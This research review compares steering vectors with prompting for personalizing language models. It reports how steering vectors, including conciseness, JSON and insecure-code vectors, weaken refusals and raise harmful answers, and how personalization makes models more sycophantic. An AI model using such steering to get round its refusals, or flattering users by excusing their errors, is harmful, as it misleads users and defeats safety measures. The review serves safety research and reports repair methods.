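When a trait has a name, a user or provider can ask for it in a prompt. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison of prompting and steering so far, with 23 methods, 15 measures and two Gemma 2 models. For each of 500 concepts, a language model wrote a short instruction as the prompting baseline. No steering method expressed the concepts more strongly than this baseline without also doing more damage overall to qualities such as fluency, knowledge and mathematics. One of the stronger methods, A-PSR, raised concept expression in the larger model by 1.30 points on a scale from 0 to 2, but lowered the other scores by an average of 0.12 on a common scale. Steering did offer finer control, because an operator can keep raising its strength, and a prompt has no equivalent setting.

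A-PSR comes from Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, who looked at why simple vectors do worse than prompts. They measured how a prompt changes a model's activations and found large changes at some tokens and almost none at others. Ordinary steering pushes equally hard at every token. Their method learns where to push:

h′ = h + α · max(0, w·h + b) · v

Training adjusts w, b and v so that the steered activations resemble those that a successful prompt produces. A-PSR does this at every layer. AxBench combines concept expression, fluency and relevance into a score from 0 to 2. In the larger Gemma model, a simple difference vector scored 0.32, a prompt 1.08 and A-PSR 1.12. This is consistent with the later comparison, because a method can score higher on those three qualities and still do more damage on a wider set of measures.

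Prompting and steering also work together. In Heyman and Vandeputte's tests of formatting instructions on the same Gemma model, a prompt alone achieved 85.7 percent accuracy. Adding a trained single-layer version of their steering raised accuracy to 93.1 percent, with almost no loss of coherence.

None of these comparisons involved individual users, and A-PSR needs a prompt that already produces the trait. For habits nobody can name, the fair alternative is to show the model the user's old texts, but results conflict on whether this helps. For headlines, Chen and colleagues found that retrieved texts lowered ROUGE-L from 0.131 to 0.113, while Du and colleagues found that five old texts raised it from 0.130 to 0.151. A badly designed prompt makes steering look better than it is. All of the tests used fairly small open models, because steering requires access to a model's activations. They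 don't show how steering would compare with prompting in the much stronger models that large companies run.

### Individual vectors and shared ones

A user vector should also do better than a single vector for everybody. Wang and colleagues tested something close to this with UPSHIFT, the method that learns from corrections. They simulated 40 users from public LinkedIn profiles and asked another model, given the same profile, which responses each user would prefer. The results are Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where a lead of D points corresponds to an expected win rate of

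1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

With the best settings, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 241 points higher when steered with users' own vectors than when unsteered, a win rate of about 80 percent. Users' own vectors beat other users' vectors by only 32 to 105 points across both model sizes, a win rate of about 55 to 65 percent. This second comparison, which covered just five users, suggests that a vector carries something specific to the user, but that another user's vector would have provided much of the benefit. The LinkedIn profiles list jobs and education rather than preferences, so the personal part is a model's guess at what someone with that career would like.

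Two studies used choices by real people from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 participants from 75 countries gave feedback on model responses, often about questions of value. In a TU Delft bachelor's thesis, *Training-Free Personalisation of LLMs*, Diaconescu (2026) steered Llama 3.1-8B toward the level of toxicity that participants preferred. On the hardest kinds of prompts, a shared vector brought the responses 24 to 31 percent closer to that level. The individual version mixed a few safety directions in proportions based on each person's preferences. It shifted the model toward the person's preferred response in about 60 percent of cases. This was the best result of any version, but with a sample of 197, its lead was within sampling error.

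The stronger study is by Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*. They didn't steer a model. They predicted which of two responses a person would choose, using a score with a shared part and an individual part:

r = e · V(w + δ)

Here e is a reward model's activation for the response, V is a small set of directions that all users share, w holds the weights for the whole population, and δ is the difference between one person's weights and w. If δ captures real individual taste, setting it to zero should make the predictions worse.

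The individual part of the steering made no measurable difference to accuracy. In a sample of 200 people from the Community Alignment dataset, with a median of 225 choices each, it changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The result was no better for people with at least 250 choices. For new users with only five choices, the individual part lowered accuracy by about 1.2 points because it fitted noise. On both datasets, a person's own steering direction predicted their choices about as well as a randomly chosen stranger's direction did.

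A result like this could just mean that the method can't find individual preferences, so Eldagla and colleagues tested it on preferences they had planted. For artificial users with known preferences, a user's own direction beat another user's by about 40 percentage points. When they planted two opposing preferences in the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54 to 83 percent. This shows that the method can find strong, simple differences between people, but it could still miss weaker ones, or ones that this reward model's activations don't represent well.

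*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) also describes the evidence for personalization as mixed and offers a theoretical condition for when individual data should help. The users, taken together, must differ in every underlying preference that could change which response is best. If they differ only in preferences that don't affect which response is best, individual data cannot help.

Individual vectors may still be useful for writing style, since people differ visibly in punctuation and sentence length, perhaps more than in which of two chatbot answers they choose. But the main comparisons for StyleVector, GLASS and Fleet Pilot don't include a run with another user's vector, so it's unclear how much of their gains depends on using each user's own vector. Until someone runs that test, a shared vector is a sensible starting point for new users. Xuan and colleagues designed an assistant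 that works somewhat like this, drifting back to its behavior for the general population when a user gives little feedback.

### What the benchmarks leave out

No one in these tests judged drafts that a model had written for them. The word-overlap scores are valid only if people want what they would have written themselves, but the woman with the curt emails may want her complaints to sound more diplomatic than the ones she usually writes. Most of the other tests use language models in place of people. Fan and colleagues found that their judge agreed well with human annotators about whether a trait was present, but this check didn't cover whether anyone liked the result.

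The tests are also short. PrefEval comes closest to testing extended use. In this benchmark, the user states a preference and, after a long stretch of unrelated dialogue, asks a question to which the preference applies. Wang and colleagues found that steering raised the share of suitable answers from 68.8 to 76.4 percent. PrefEval measures whether a model forgets a preference within one conversation, but it doesn't test months of use, during which the user's corrections change the vector, which in turn affects what the user sees.

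Scores for style and preference can also miss changes in content. If the woman's email reads "You missed the deadline on the 4th" and the contract gives the 14th, a draft that corrects the date loses points, while one that repeats her mistake gets a perfect 1. Similarly, Wang and colleagues warn that users may favor unwarranted confidence, sycophancy or unsafe content, and that a method can raise its win rate with preference judges by supplying these.

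## Laboratory tests of what steering does to safety behavior

A vector built for another purpose can still change a model's safety behavior. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) made a shared vector that shortens answers, which is about as close as this research comes to the woman with the curt emails. They added it to Qwen2.5-7B and sent the model harmful requests in seven forms, one plain and six designed to get around refusals. On average, the unsteered model answered 24.5 percent of the requests unsafely, and the steered model answered 32.5 percent unsafely.

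Most tests of this kind measure how often a model refuses requests. Refusals are easy to count, usually with another language model as the judge, and refusing dangerous requests is a rule that providers generally apply to everyone. Steering may have different effects on other norms a provider might want to protect, such as honesty.

### Why a harmless vector can weaken refusals

Researchers find the refusal direction much as they find a user vector, by averaging a model's activations on harmful requests and subtracting the average on harmless ones. The more of this direction an activation contains, the more likely the model is to refuse. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) found that a single direction was enough to control safety refusals in two small models.

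In a simplified picture, the model declines when r·h, the extent of the activation h along the refusal direction r, passes some threshold. Steering changes that quantity to

r·(h + αv) = r·h + α(r·v)

If the user vector v points partly against r, the last term is negative and the same for every request. The model still refuses requests far above the threshold, but it may answer borderline ones. The test of the conciseness vector fits this explanation fairly well. Unsafe answers to plain requests rose by only 2.2 percentage points, from 2.4 percent, while those to one reworded form rose by 26 points. But for another form they fell by 21 points, which a uniform shift can't explain.

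Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, got a similar result with a vector for answering in JSON, a format programs use to exchange data. They built the vector from harmless requests with and without an instruction to answer in JSON. In Llama 2 7B, it raised the share of valid JSON from 61 to 74 percent, but the share of plainly worded harmful requests that got a harmful answer also rose, from 0 to 11.5 percent. A vector for general compliance, also built from harmless instructions, raised the share of harmful answers more, from 2 to 38.5 percent in Llama 3 8B.

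The damage seems to start with the opening words. Xiong and colleagues compared the model's next-token probabilities with and without steering, using KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The difference was largest in the first few tokens, where a model starts either apologizing or answering. If the answer begins with a curly bracket, the model has skipped the apology and tends to keep answering. The woman's vector might have the same effect, because refusals usually open with a polite phrase and her emails never do, but nobody has tested this.

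### Predicting the damage from overlap

If overlap with the refusal direction causes the damage, a vector's cosine similarity to that direction should predict how much harm it does. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested this on six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, using shared vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. Some vectors raised the share of unsafe answers by as much as 57 percentage points, and others lowered it by up to 50.

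In five of the six models, cosine similarity explained at least 85 percent of the variation in how strongly the vectors affected safety. In the smallest model, it explained almost none. These figures are for the form of request that showed the effect most clearly, and the reported statistics suggest that each fit rests on only about nine vectors. The pattern is still strong, and the effect goes in the direction the simple picture predicts.

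The effect was also larger in larger models. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, a cosine lower by 0.1 was associated with about 19 more points of unsafe answers per unit of steering strength, compared with about 13 in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. This is a reason for caution about much larger commercial models, although results from four sizes of one model family can't establish that the trend continues that far.

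Vectors for some traits, including sycophancy and openness, generally made models less safe. A user vector can encode a preference for agreement, so it could have the same effect. Vectors that point toward the refusal direction make a model decline harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Steering could therefore give one user an assistant that is too permissive and another user one that is too cautious.

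A vector that barely overlaps with the refusal direction can still be unsafe, however. *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports that steering in random directions raised harmful compliance from 0 to between 1 and 13 percent. A random direction is almost at right angles to the refusal direction, so overlap is very unlikely to be the cause. New users' vectors are mostly noise, so they might carry some of this risk whatever the users' style.

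### Removing the overlap by hand

The obvious repair is to subtract the part of the user vector that lies along the refusal direction. In an example with only two numbers per activation, the first of which stands for style, the refusal direction is r = (0, 1) and the user vector is v = (3, −4). The user vector has length 5, so its cosine similarity to r is −4/5, a far larger overlap than one would expect from a writing style.

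The overlap is r·v = −4. Removing it gives

v − (r·v)r = (3, −4) − (−4)(0, 1) = (3, 0)

The result is shorter than the original vector, so a provider that wants all vectors to have the same length would multiply it by 5/3, which gives (5, 0). This rescaling increases the style part from 3 to 5, or by two thirds. At the same steering strength, the woman's drafts would become noticeably more curt, and the provider would have to lower the strength to 0.6 of its old value to restore the earlier style. With a smaller overlap, such as a cosine of −0.2, the style part would grow by only 2 percent.

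Suppose a harmful request has the activation (1, 6) and the model declines whenever the second number is above 3. Adding the original vector at a strength of 1 gives (4, 2), so the model answers. Adding the repaired vector gives (6, 6), so the model declines.

This projection works much less well in real models. Li and colleagues applied it to all their vectors, without the rescaling, and the average change in unsafe answers shrank by only 15 to 25 percent in the five larger models. They suggest this is because later layers can turn what remains of the vector back into a push against refusal, and because refusal probably depends on more than one direction.

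The results of Wang, Miehling and colleagues support the second reason. One direction was enough to control safety refusals, but three extraction methods could give distinct directions that worked about equally well. Removing a vector's overlap with one of these directions can leave its overlap with another. In the example, suppose (−0.8, 0.6) also controls refusals. The original vector's overlap with it is −4.8, and the projection reduces this only to −2.4. Restoring the vector's length brings the overlap back to −4.0, so the full repair removes only a sixth of it.

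Wang, Miehling and colleagues also looked at refusals unrelated to safety, such as those caused by an instruction to decline every request. Even five directions didn't fully capture these refusals. A provider that enforces some rules through written instructions therefore can't assume that protecting the safety refusal direction also protects those rules.

### Constrained Ablation for Safe Steering

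Li and Kasneci's method, Constrained Ablation for Safe Steering, doesn't assume that the known refusal direction is the right one to remove. It learns which direction to take out of a particular vector by watching what the steered model does. The method starts with a random direction u of length one, removes it from the steering vector and restores the original length:

v* = (v − (u·v)u) · |v| / |v − (u·v)u|

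Gradient descent then adjusts u to meet three aims. On harmful requests, refusal words such as "sorry" and "cannot" should be at least as likely in the first four tokens with the repaired vector as without steering, so that refusals are kept. On prompts that bring out the trait, the next-token probabilities should stay close to those under the original vector, to keep the wanted effect. On requests that sound alarming but are harmless, refusal words shouldn't become more likely, to avoid adding false refusals.

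The aims conflict, since a model that declines everything is perfectly safe. Li and Kasneci therefore minimize only the loss of refusals and put limits on the other two:

minimize L_refusal(u), subject to L_effect(u) ≤ ε and L_false(u) ≤ 0

Here ε is the maximum change in the wanted effect that the provider will tolerate, measured by KL divergence. In practice, the software minimizes the sum L_refusal + λ₁(L_effect − ε) + λ₂L_false. It raises a term's λ when the vector exceeds that term's limit and lowers that λ when the vector is below the limit.

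The main tests covered three traits that can be steered reliably: corrigibility (accepting correction), power-seeking and self-awareness. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests answered unsafely at a steering strength of 1, averaged over the traits and the seven forms of request. The figure in brackets is for the worst single combination of trait and form.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama 3.1-8B |
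|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5 (43.5) | 9.0 (20.6) | 1.5 (4.7) |
| Original vector | 35.0 (63.5) | 26.8 (59.5) | 12.5 (51.2) |
| After simple projection | 33.6 (61.4) | 18.8 (35.9) | 10.8 (51.4) |
| After the learned repair | 15.7 (29.5) | 7.5 (20.3) | 2.3 (8.3) |

Simple projection removed 45 percent of the increase in the 14-billion-parameter model but only about 15 percent in the other two. The learned repair removed nearly all of it in Llama and more than all of it in both Qwen models. It also worked on three forms of request that were not used in its training. On average, the repaired vectors had 88 to 113 percent of the original effect, depending on the model. The false refusal rate stayed within about 3 percentage points of the unsteered rate.

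Both limits were necessary. When Li and Kasneci dropped the limit on false refusals for one trait in Llama, false refusals rose by 13 points, and when they dropped both limits, false refusals rose by 50. For power-seeking in the 14-billion-parameter model, the strictest setting of ε kept 93 percent of the wanted effect and brought unsafe answers below the unsteered rate. The loosest setting reduced unsafe answers by only about one more point and kept 40 percent of the effect.

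The repaired corrigibility vector did worse than its average on one form of request. At a strength of 1.5, it still raised unsafe answers in Llama by 12.5 points, though the original had raised them by 47. With the repaired conciseness vector, unsafe answers fell to 12.2 percent, about half the unsteered rate, and the model's answers stayed as short as with the original vector.

### Vectors taken from narrow training

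Steering can have side effects besides weakened refusals. Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, sometimes makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects too, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, showed that a steering vector can carry this effect into a model that never had the training.

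Cao and colleagues first trained a copy of a model on insecure code. They gave the original and the copy the same 6,000 programming requests, subtracted the original's activations from the copy's, and averaged the differences. They then added the resulting vector to the original model and sent it harmful requests on subjects such as fraud and disinformation. On one set of requests, steering raised Qwen3.5-27B's rate of coherent harmful answers from zero to 23 percent, compared with 20 percent for the trained copy. Steering increased harmful answers in all six models. Vectors from training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports also increased them in the one model where the researchers tried those vectors.

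Vectors from training on secure code had no comparable effect, so the cause is what the training taught, not steering itself. A user vector normally comes from a person's texts rather than from a retrained model, so this evidence is indirect. It would apply more directly if a provider trained an adapter on one user's data and then condensed it into a vector. None of these studies tested what happens when someone's history is full of bad advice, for example because they sell dubious supplements. A vector built from those texts might carry only the sales patter, or it might carry something broader.

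### Limits on steering strength

A provider could apply the same vectors less strongly. In Li and Kasneci's figures for the 14-billion-parameter model, the original vectors raised unsafe answers by about 8 points at a strength of 0.5, 18 at 1 and 26 at 1.5. Halving the strength roughly halves this increase, but it also weakens the style meant for the user.

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) suggests choosing the strength in two steps. The operator finds the highest strength at which the output hasn't clearly degenerated, then looks below it for the setting that shows the most of the trait at an acceptable loss of quality. This is sensible for fluency, but it can miss safety problems. When Cao and colleagues varied the strength of their insecure-code vector, harmful answers rose from 0.3 percent at a strength of 1 to 37 percent at 2.5, then fell to zero at 5 because the model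 had stopped producing coherent text. The most dangerous settings were in the middle, and a cap based on broken output might well allow them.

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, set a stricter kind of limit. For each vector, Raj picked the strength with the largest effect among those that kept losses on three tests of knowledge and reasoning within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, even at the pessimistic end of the margin of error. Raj then tested the same settings on new questions. With a 1-point limit, only 37.5 percent of the settings still had their effect and stayed within the limit. With a 3-point limit, 73 percent did, and a 5-point limit helped little more.

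None of Raj's three tests measured refusals, although a provider could add one that does. Settings that passed could still harm abilities the tests didn't cover. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, found a related gap when they steered models to decline fewer harmless requests and to make fewer claims unsupported by a source text. The steered models largely passed the standard checks, including checks on closely related behavior, but consistently failed to maintain that related behavior when conditions changed.

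### Null-space constraints

*AlphaSteer* uses a null-space constraint, which approaches the problem from the other side. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, wanted to add a push toward refusal without making the model decline ordinary requests. Instead of adding the same vector every time, they multiply the activation by a trained matrix M and add the result:

h′ = h + λMh

The null space consists of the directions in which the activations for harmless requests have almost no component. *AlphaSteer* builds M to respond only to those directions, so Mh is close to zero for a harmless request. Within that constraint, it fits M so that Mh is close to the refusal direction for harmful requests.

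In the two-number example, suppose harmless requests have activations whose second number is 0, such as (4, 0), while a harmful one has (4, 2). A matrix that keeps only the second number turns the harmless activation into (0, 0), which changes nothing, and the harmful one into (0, 2), which adds to refusal.

This protects harmless requests from a safety vector, whereas the provider here wants to protect safety from a user vector. But the two could work together, and the idea is attractive because one matrix could serve every user. The difficulty is that a user vector added earlier in the computation changes what the matrix reads:

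M(h + αv) = Mh + αMv

With the unrepaired vector (3, −4) at a strength of 1, the harmful request becomes (7, −2) and the matrix now adds (0, −2), so the safeguard pushes the model further away from refusing. With (5, 0), the request becomes (9, 2) and the matrix works as intended. A provider could check that Mv is close to zero for each user, or train M on activations that already include a range of user vectors. Sheng and colleagues did not design *AlphaSteer* for this combination.

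### From a few vectors to millions

The learned repair has the best results of these methods, but Li and Kasneci tested it mainly on three traits, in models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They tested three more traits in a single model. They used only named traits and shared vectors.

The most obvious obstacle is computing time. Each repair took about 90 minutes on a high-end graphics processor for the smaller models and 120 minutes on a newer one for the largest. That is at least 200 times as long as StyleVector takes to prepare a user's vector. At 90 minutes each, repairs for a million users would take 1.5 million processor hours, or about two months on a thousand processors. Each time new feedback changed a user's vector, it would need another repair.

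A shared repair would take far less work than a separate one for each vector. Li and Kasneci averaged the directions they had removed for their three main traits, then removed that average from a sycophancy vector that hadn't been used to compute it. The original sycophancy vector raised unsafe answers in Qwen2.5-7B by 10.6 points. The shared repair cut that increase to 4.7 points, a little over half, while a repair made for that vector brought unsafe answers 5.5 points below the unsteered rate. The shared repair's result is useful, but it covers only one vector in one model. The directions removed for different traits were similar but not identical, with cosines between 0.24 and 0.84, and personal writing styles may vary more than that.

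A shared repair also suits systems such as Fleet Pilot, which combine stored directions anew for each request. If the provider removes the same direction u from all the stored vectors, no weighted sum of them can contain u. If each stored vector has had a different direction removed, one vector can reintroduce the direction removed from another. The provider would then have to test the combinations or repair each one after it forms, and at 90 minutes per repair, the second option is too slow to use during a conversation.

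Other parts of the method should transfer more easily. The harmful and harmless prompts can be the same for everyone. Li and Kasneci used 800 to 900 prompts per trait to check the wanted effect. The woman has ten emails, but the check only compares the model's output under the old and new vectors, so a common set of writing tasks might work for all users.

Even after a successful repair, safety might differ between users. In Qwen2.5-7B, the rates of unsafe answers after repair were 19.0 percent for the sycophancy vector, 12.5 percent for a vector that favors immediate rewards and 12.2 percent for the conciseness vector. All three are below the unsteered model's 24.5 percent, but the same harmful request would still be more likely to succeed for one user than for another. The method reduces unsafe answers as far as its two limits allow, which varies by vector. A provider that wants the rule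 to hold equally for everyone would also need a common target.

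## Laboratory tests of flattery and manipulation in personalized models

In most tests of flattery in personalized models, researchers add a user's profile, memories or old conversations to the model's input and measure how much more often the model agrees with that user. A few tests use steering vectors, but these are shared vectors for agreement or praise, not vectors made from one person's data. The text-based results show what models tend to do when they have information about a person. Providers can't use these results to estimate how large the effect of a user vector would be, because a vector changes the model's activations rather than its input.

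### Stored profiles and agreement

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) came closest to everyday use. Over two weeks, 38 students at US colleges each asked the researchers' chatbot about 90 of their usual questions. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong in all ten. A reply counted as sycophantic only if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

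Each model answered without context, then with a student's conversations in its input, and finally with a memory profile distilled from those conversations. The table shows the share of sycophantic replies without context and the estimated change, in percentage points, with each kind of context.

| Model | No context | Change with conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
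| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No clear change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No clear change | No clear change |

With a memory profile, Gemini 2.5 Pro excused the user in about three quarters of its replies, up from under a third. The short profile had more effect than the full conversations behind it. It came with an instruction to personalize, and Jain and colleagues suspect that such instructions matter more than the information itself. In the two models they checked, how well the model understood the student's personality made no clear difference.

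Sycophantic replies also became more common when the researchers filled the input with synthetic conversations about facts and writing tasks, which weren't about any particular person. They rose by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout, 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5 in GPT 4.1 Mini. The Llama figure is uncertain because the model answered with gibberish after many of these conversations, and the researchers had to exclude 55 percent of them. Even so, part of what looks like personalization may just be a reaction to a long input.

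Jain and colleagues also had the students rate how closely political explanations matched their own views. Adding a student's conversations made no difference on average, but it raised the rating by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale when the model inferred the student's politics very accurately. So a model needs some information about a user to echo her politics, though apparently not to excuse her behavior.

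Two larger studies also found that profiles matter more than past conversations. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with a profile, with retrieved memories, with both and with neither. A score of 100 means a reply doesn't drift toward the user's preferences at all. GPT-5.4 scored 76 without personalization, 73 with memories and 10 with a profile.

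Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, gave 14 models 3,298 messages from made-up users, each containing a claim. Annotations recorded whether the claim deserved agreement, so the researchers could count only unwarranted agreement. A one-paragraph profile of the user, placed directly before the message, raised unwarranted agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average. It rose in every model, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini).

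The effect shrank as the distance between the profile and the message grew. When about 32,000 tokens of science and coding questions separated them, the increase was only 2.4 points. A user vector probably wouldn't fade this way, because it is reapplied at every token.

Complete memory systems, which automatically select what to store and retrieve, also made models more compliant. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared four such systems with a no-memory baseline and found that overall scores fell by 26 to 61 percent with memory. But three quarters of its 1,700 questions test for irrelevant or repetitive personalization, so the 400 questions on sycophancy are more relevant here. On these, GPT-4o-mini's score for resisting false statements related to the user's profile fell from 81 out of 100 to between 38 and 44, and its score for not siding with the user in moral dilemmas fell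 from 83 to between 43 and 51.

A third set of questions prompted the model to confirm memories it didn't have. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 26 on these even with no memory system, which means much of the failure is unrelated to personalization. Hu and colleagues also found that, after adjusting for length, the models gave retrieved memories more than twice as much attention as the user's question, even when the memories were irrelevant.

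Wang, Wu and colleagues reduced sycophancy somewhat by telling models to consider, before answering, whether they needed the profile and memories. GPT-5.4-mini's score for resisting sycophancy rose from 20 to 48, still far below its score of over 99 without personalization. The instruction worked much better against needless mentions of personal details, which are presumably easier for a model to detect in its own draft.

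### Why the results differ

In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) found that personalization can also make a model more independent. They gave nine models descriptions of made-up people with randomly chosen traits, without telling the models how to use the descriptions. A judge model then compared replies written with and without the description. If the description made no difference, each kind of reply should win half the time.

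On questions asking for personal advice, the personalized reply was more emotionally validating in 66 percent of comparisons and more hedged in 70 percent, but more accepting of the user's view of the problem in only 27 percent. The models had become warmer but questioned the user's assumptions more often. In debates, where the user disagreed with a position the model had argued for, the personalized reply was more open to the user's view in 73 percent of comparisons.

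Kelley and Riedl attribute this to the model's role. An adviser can use what it knows about a person to diagnose the problem, while a social peer uses it to stay on good terms. This is plausible, but the advice and debate tasks also differed in subject and format, so role may not explain everything. If they are right, the profile of the woman with the curt emails could make an assistant more critical when she asks for advice on a complaint and more yielding when she argues back.

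Kelley and Riedl also used dilemmas from the Reddit forum that Jain and colleagues drew on, but with these dilemmas the description had no consistent effect on how much responsibility the models gave the user. Several differences between the studies could explain why only Jain and colleagues found a large effect. They told the models to personalize and used profiles of real students, whereas Kelley and Riedl gave no such instruction and rewrote each story in neutral language, which removes some of the user's own case. The two teams also tested mostly different models. Neither team varied these factors one at a time.

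The studies also define sycophancy differently. Wang, Wu and colleagues measured how far a reply moved from a general answer toward the user's preferences. An accurate recommendation could lose points on that scale for suiting the user's taste. Bhattacharjee and colleagues excluded warranted agreement, which is one reason to expect their 7-point increase to look small beside a fall from 76 to 10.

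The studies also seem to disagree about whether it matters whose profile the model sees. Wang, Wu and colleagues took 1,000 queries that had produced sycophantic replies and repeated them under 20 personalization conditions. They classed 57.8 percent of the cases as a general tendency and only 5.5 percent as specific to a particular profile. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, however, found that someone else's profile had little effect.

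One further result may reconcile the two. When Wang, Wu and colleagues reversed the preference stated in a profile, 94.8 percent of the replies reversed as well. One possible explanation, which neither team tested, is that models lean toward almost any preference in their input that is relevant to the question. A stranger's profile often contains nothing relevant to the question, so the model has no preference to lean toward.

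Kelley and Riedl tested personalization in long arguments by having one copy of Qwen3 235B defend a position for ten rounds while a second copy challenged it. A stored profile describing the challenger didn't make the defender give way more often, but rebuttals written from the challenger's supposed personal experience multiplied the odds of a switch by about 2.4. In scenarios where a user's immediate wish conflicted with a long-term goal, such rebuttals multiplied the odds that the defender would side with the wish by about 4.6.

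Despite these differences, the studies all show that information about a user usually makes a model warmer and often makes it more agreeable, and that models vary a great deal. GPT 5.1 and Claude 4.6 Opus hardly changed in the tests by Jain and by Bhattacharjee, so personalization doesn't inevitably lead to flattery.

### Separate directions for agreement and praise

Flattery seems to involve more than one direction inside a model. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) separately studied agreement with a user's false claim, agreement with a true claim, and praise for the user. They built a difference vector for each behavior, using only questions that the model answered correctly when asked neutrally, so that ignorance wouldn't count as sycophancy.

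In Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in early layers, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25, they were nearly at right angles, with a similarity of about 0.07. The praise direction's similarity to each of them stayed below 0.2 in all layers. Steering along any one of the three directions strongly changed the corresponding behavior and left the other two nearly unchanged. Most of these tests used simple arithmetic and facts, but the separation also appeared in longer conversations without a fixed template.

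"Strong email, send it" has both problems because it praises the draft and accepts the wrong deadline. A vector that reduces the praise might leave the wrong deadline in place. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) reports that most excessive praise exaggerates the quality of what users produce, which is a particular risk for an assistant that comments on drafts. Vennemeyer and colleagues' experiments used praise directed at the person, such as "You are brilliant", so their vector may not work as well on praise for an email.

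A less careful contrast mixes warranted and unwarranted agreement. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) built a steering vector by subtracting a small Llama model's average activation when it agreed from its average when it disagreed, without separating true claims from false ones. Buchan then tested the vector by giving the model opposing claims on each topic, such as "the Earth is flat" and "the Earth is round". Steering cut agreement by 89 percent on topics where the model had agreed with both claims, but it also cut agreement with correct facts, such as the Earth being round, by 14 percent.

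Part of the reason may be that Buchan steered at layer 8, since Vennemeyer and colleagues found the two kinds of agreement hardest to tell apart in the early layers. But Buchan could already see some difference between them at layer 8, which the vector didn't use.

### Vectors for skeptical roles

A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait or a role. Earlier researchers made one for sycophancy by having software turn a description of the trait into contrasting responses, then comparing the model's activations on them. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) asked whether vectors made for other purposes could also steer sycophancy. They took vectors for a Skeptic, a Judge and a Devil's Advocate from a public library, whose makers had recorded a model playing each role.

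The test used 300 philosophy questions in which the user states an opinion and the model chooses between two answers. The main measure was

s = log p(agreeing answer) − log p(other answer)

so a lower s means a weaker pull toward the user's opinion. On average, the three role vectors reduced s by 68 percent as much as a purpose-built sycophancy vector in Gemma 2 27B, and by 98 percent as much in Qwen 3 32B. The purpose-built vector had needed about 2,000 labeled examples. The role vectors needed none, although the researchers still used sycophancy questions to tune the steering strength.

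The effect was moderate in Gemma, where the Skeptic vector lowered the share of agreeing answers from 59.7 percent by 9.6 percentage points and the purpose-built vector lowered it by 8.9 points. In Qwen, random vectors of the same strength also reduced s on average, and the reductions from the role vectors were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations larger. Some of the reduction in Qwen may therefore come from disturbing the model, regardless of the vector's direction.

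Skepticism could also make a model deny things that are true. Qwen still gave the correct facts for all eight true and eight false claims tested with the Skeptic or Judge vector, but 16 claims are too few to reveal an effect as small as the one Buchan found.

The role vectors had effects similar to those of the purpose-built vector, even though their cosine similarities with it were below 0.17 in absolute value. This is another reason not to screen user vectors by direction alone. A role's name also didn't reliably predict its vector's effect. The Peacekeeper and Collaborator vectors didn't consistently increase agreement, and the Scientist and Contrarian vectors reduced it when added in Gemma but when subtracted in Qwen.

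### How ratings could add agreement to a user vector

A provider could build a user vector from thumbs-up ratings by averaging the activations for the replies a person liked and subtracting the average for those she disliked. No one seems to have published a test that measures sycophancy with such vectors, so what follows is inferred from the method and related results.

Say the assistant agrees with the woman with the curt emails in half of its replies. She likes 80 percent of the replies that agree with her and 60 percent of those that don't. Out of 100 rated replies, the counts would be:

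| | Liked | Disliked |
|---|---|---|
| Reply agrees | 40 | 10 |
| Reply disagrees | 30 | 20 |

Agreeing replies make up 40 of the 70 she liked, or 57 percent, but only 10 of the 30 she disliked, or 33 percent. If a is the average activation for agreeing replies and d the average for disagreeing ones, and nothing else differs systematically, the user vector contains

(0.57 − 0.33)(a − d) ≈ 0.24(a − d)

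This is about a quarter of a full agreement vector. At a steering strength of 4, the provider would add nearly all of it. More ratings wouldn't remove this constant part of the difference.

This can happen even if the woman isn't vain. She may know her suppliers well and usually be right about them, so the replies that agree with her deserve their ratings. But the vector doesn't record why she liked a reply. Bhattacharjee and colleagues make the same point about training data. When many claims in the data are valid, agreement can be rewarded for good reasons and the model can still learn to associate agreement with reward. Buchan's experiment also suggests that a vector built from the simple difference between agreeing and disagreeing would affect agreement with both true and false claims. When she mistakenly writes that the deadline was the 4th, the vector would push the model toward agreement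 just as it does when she is right.

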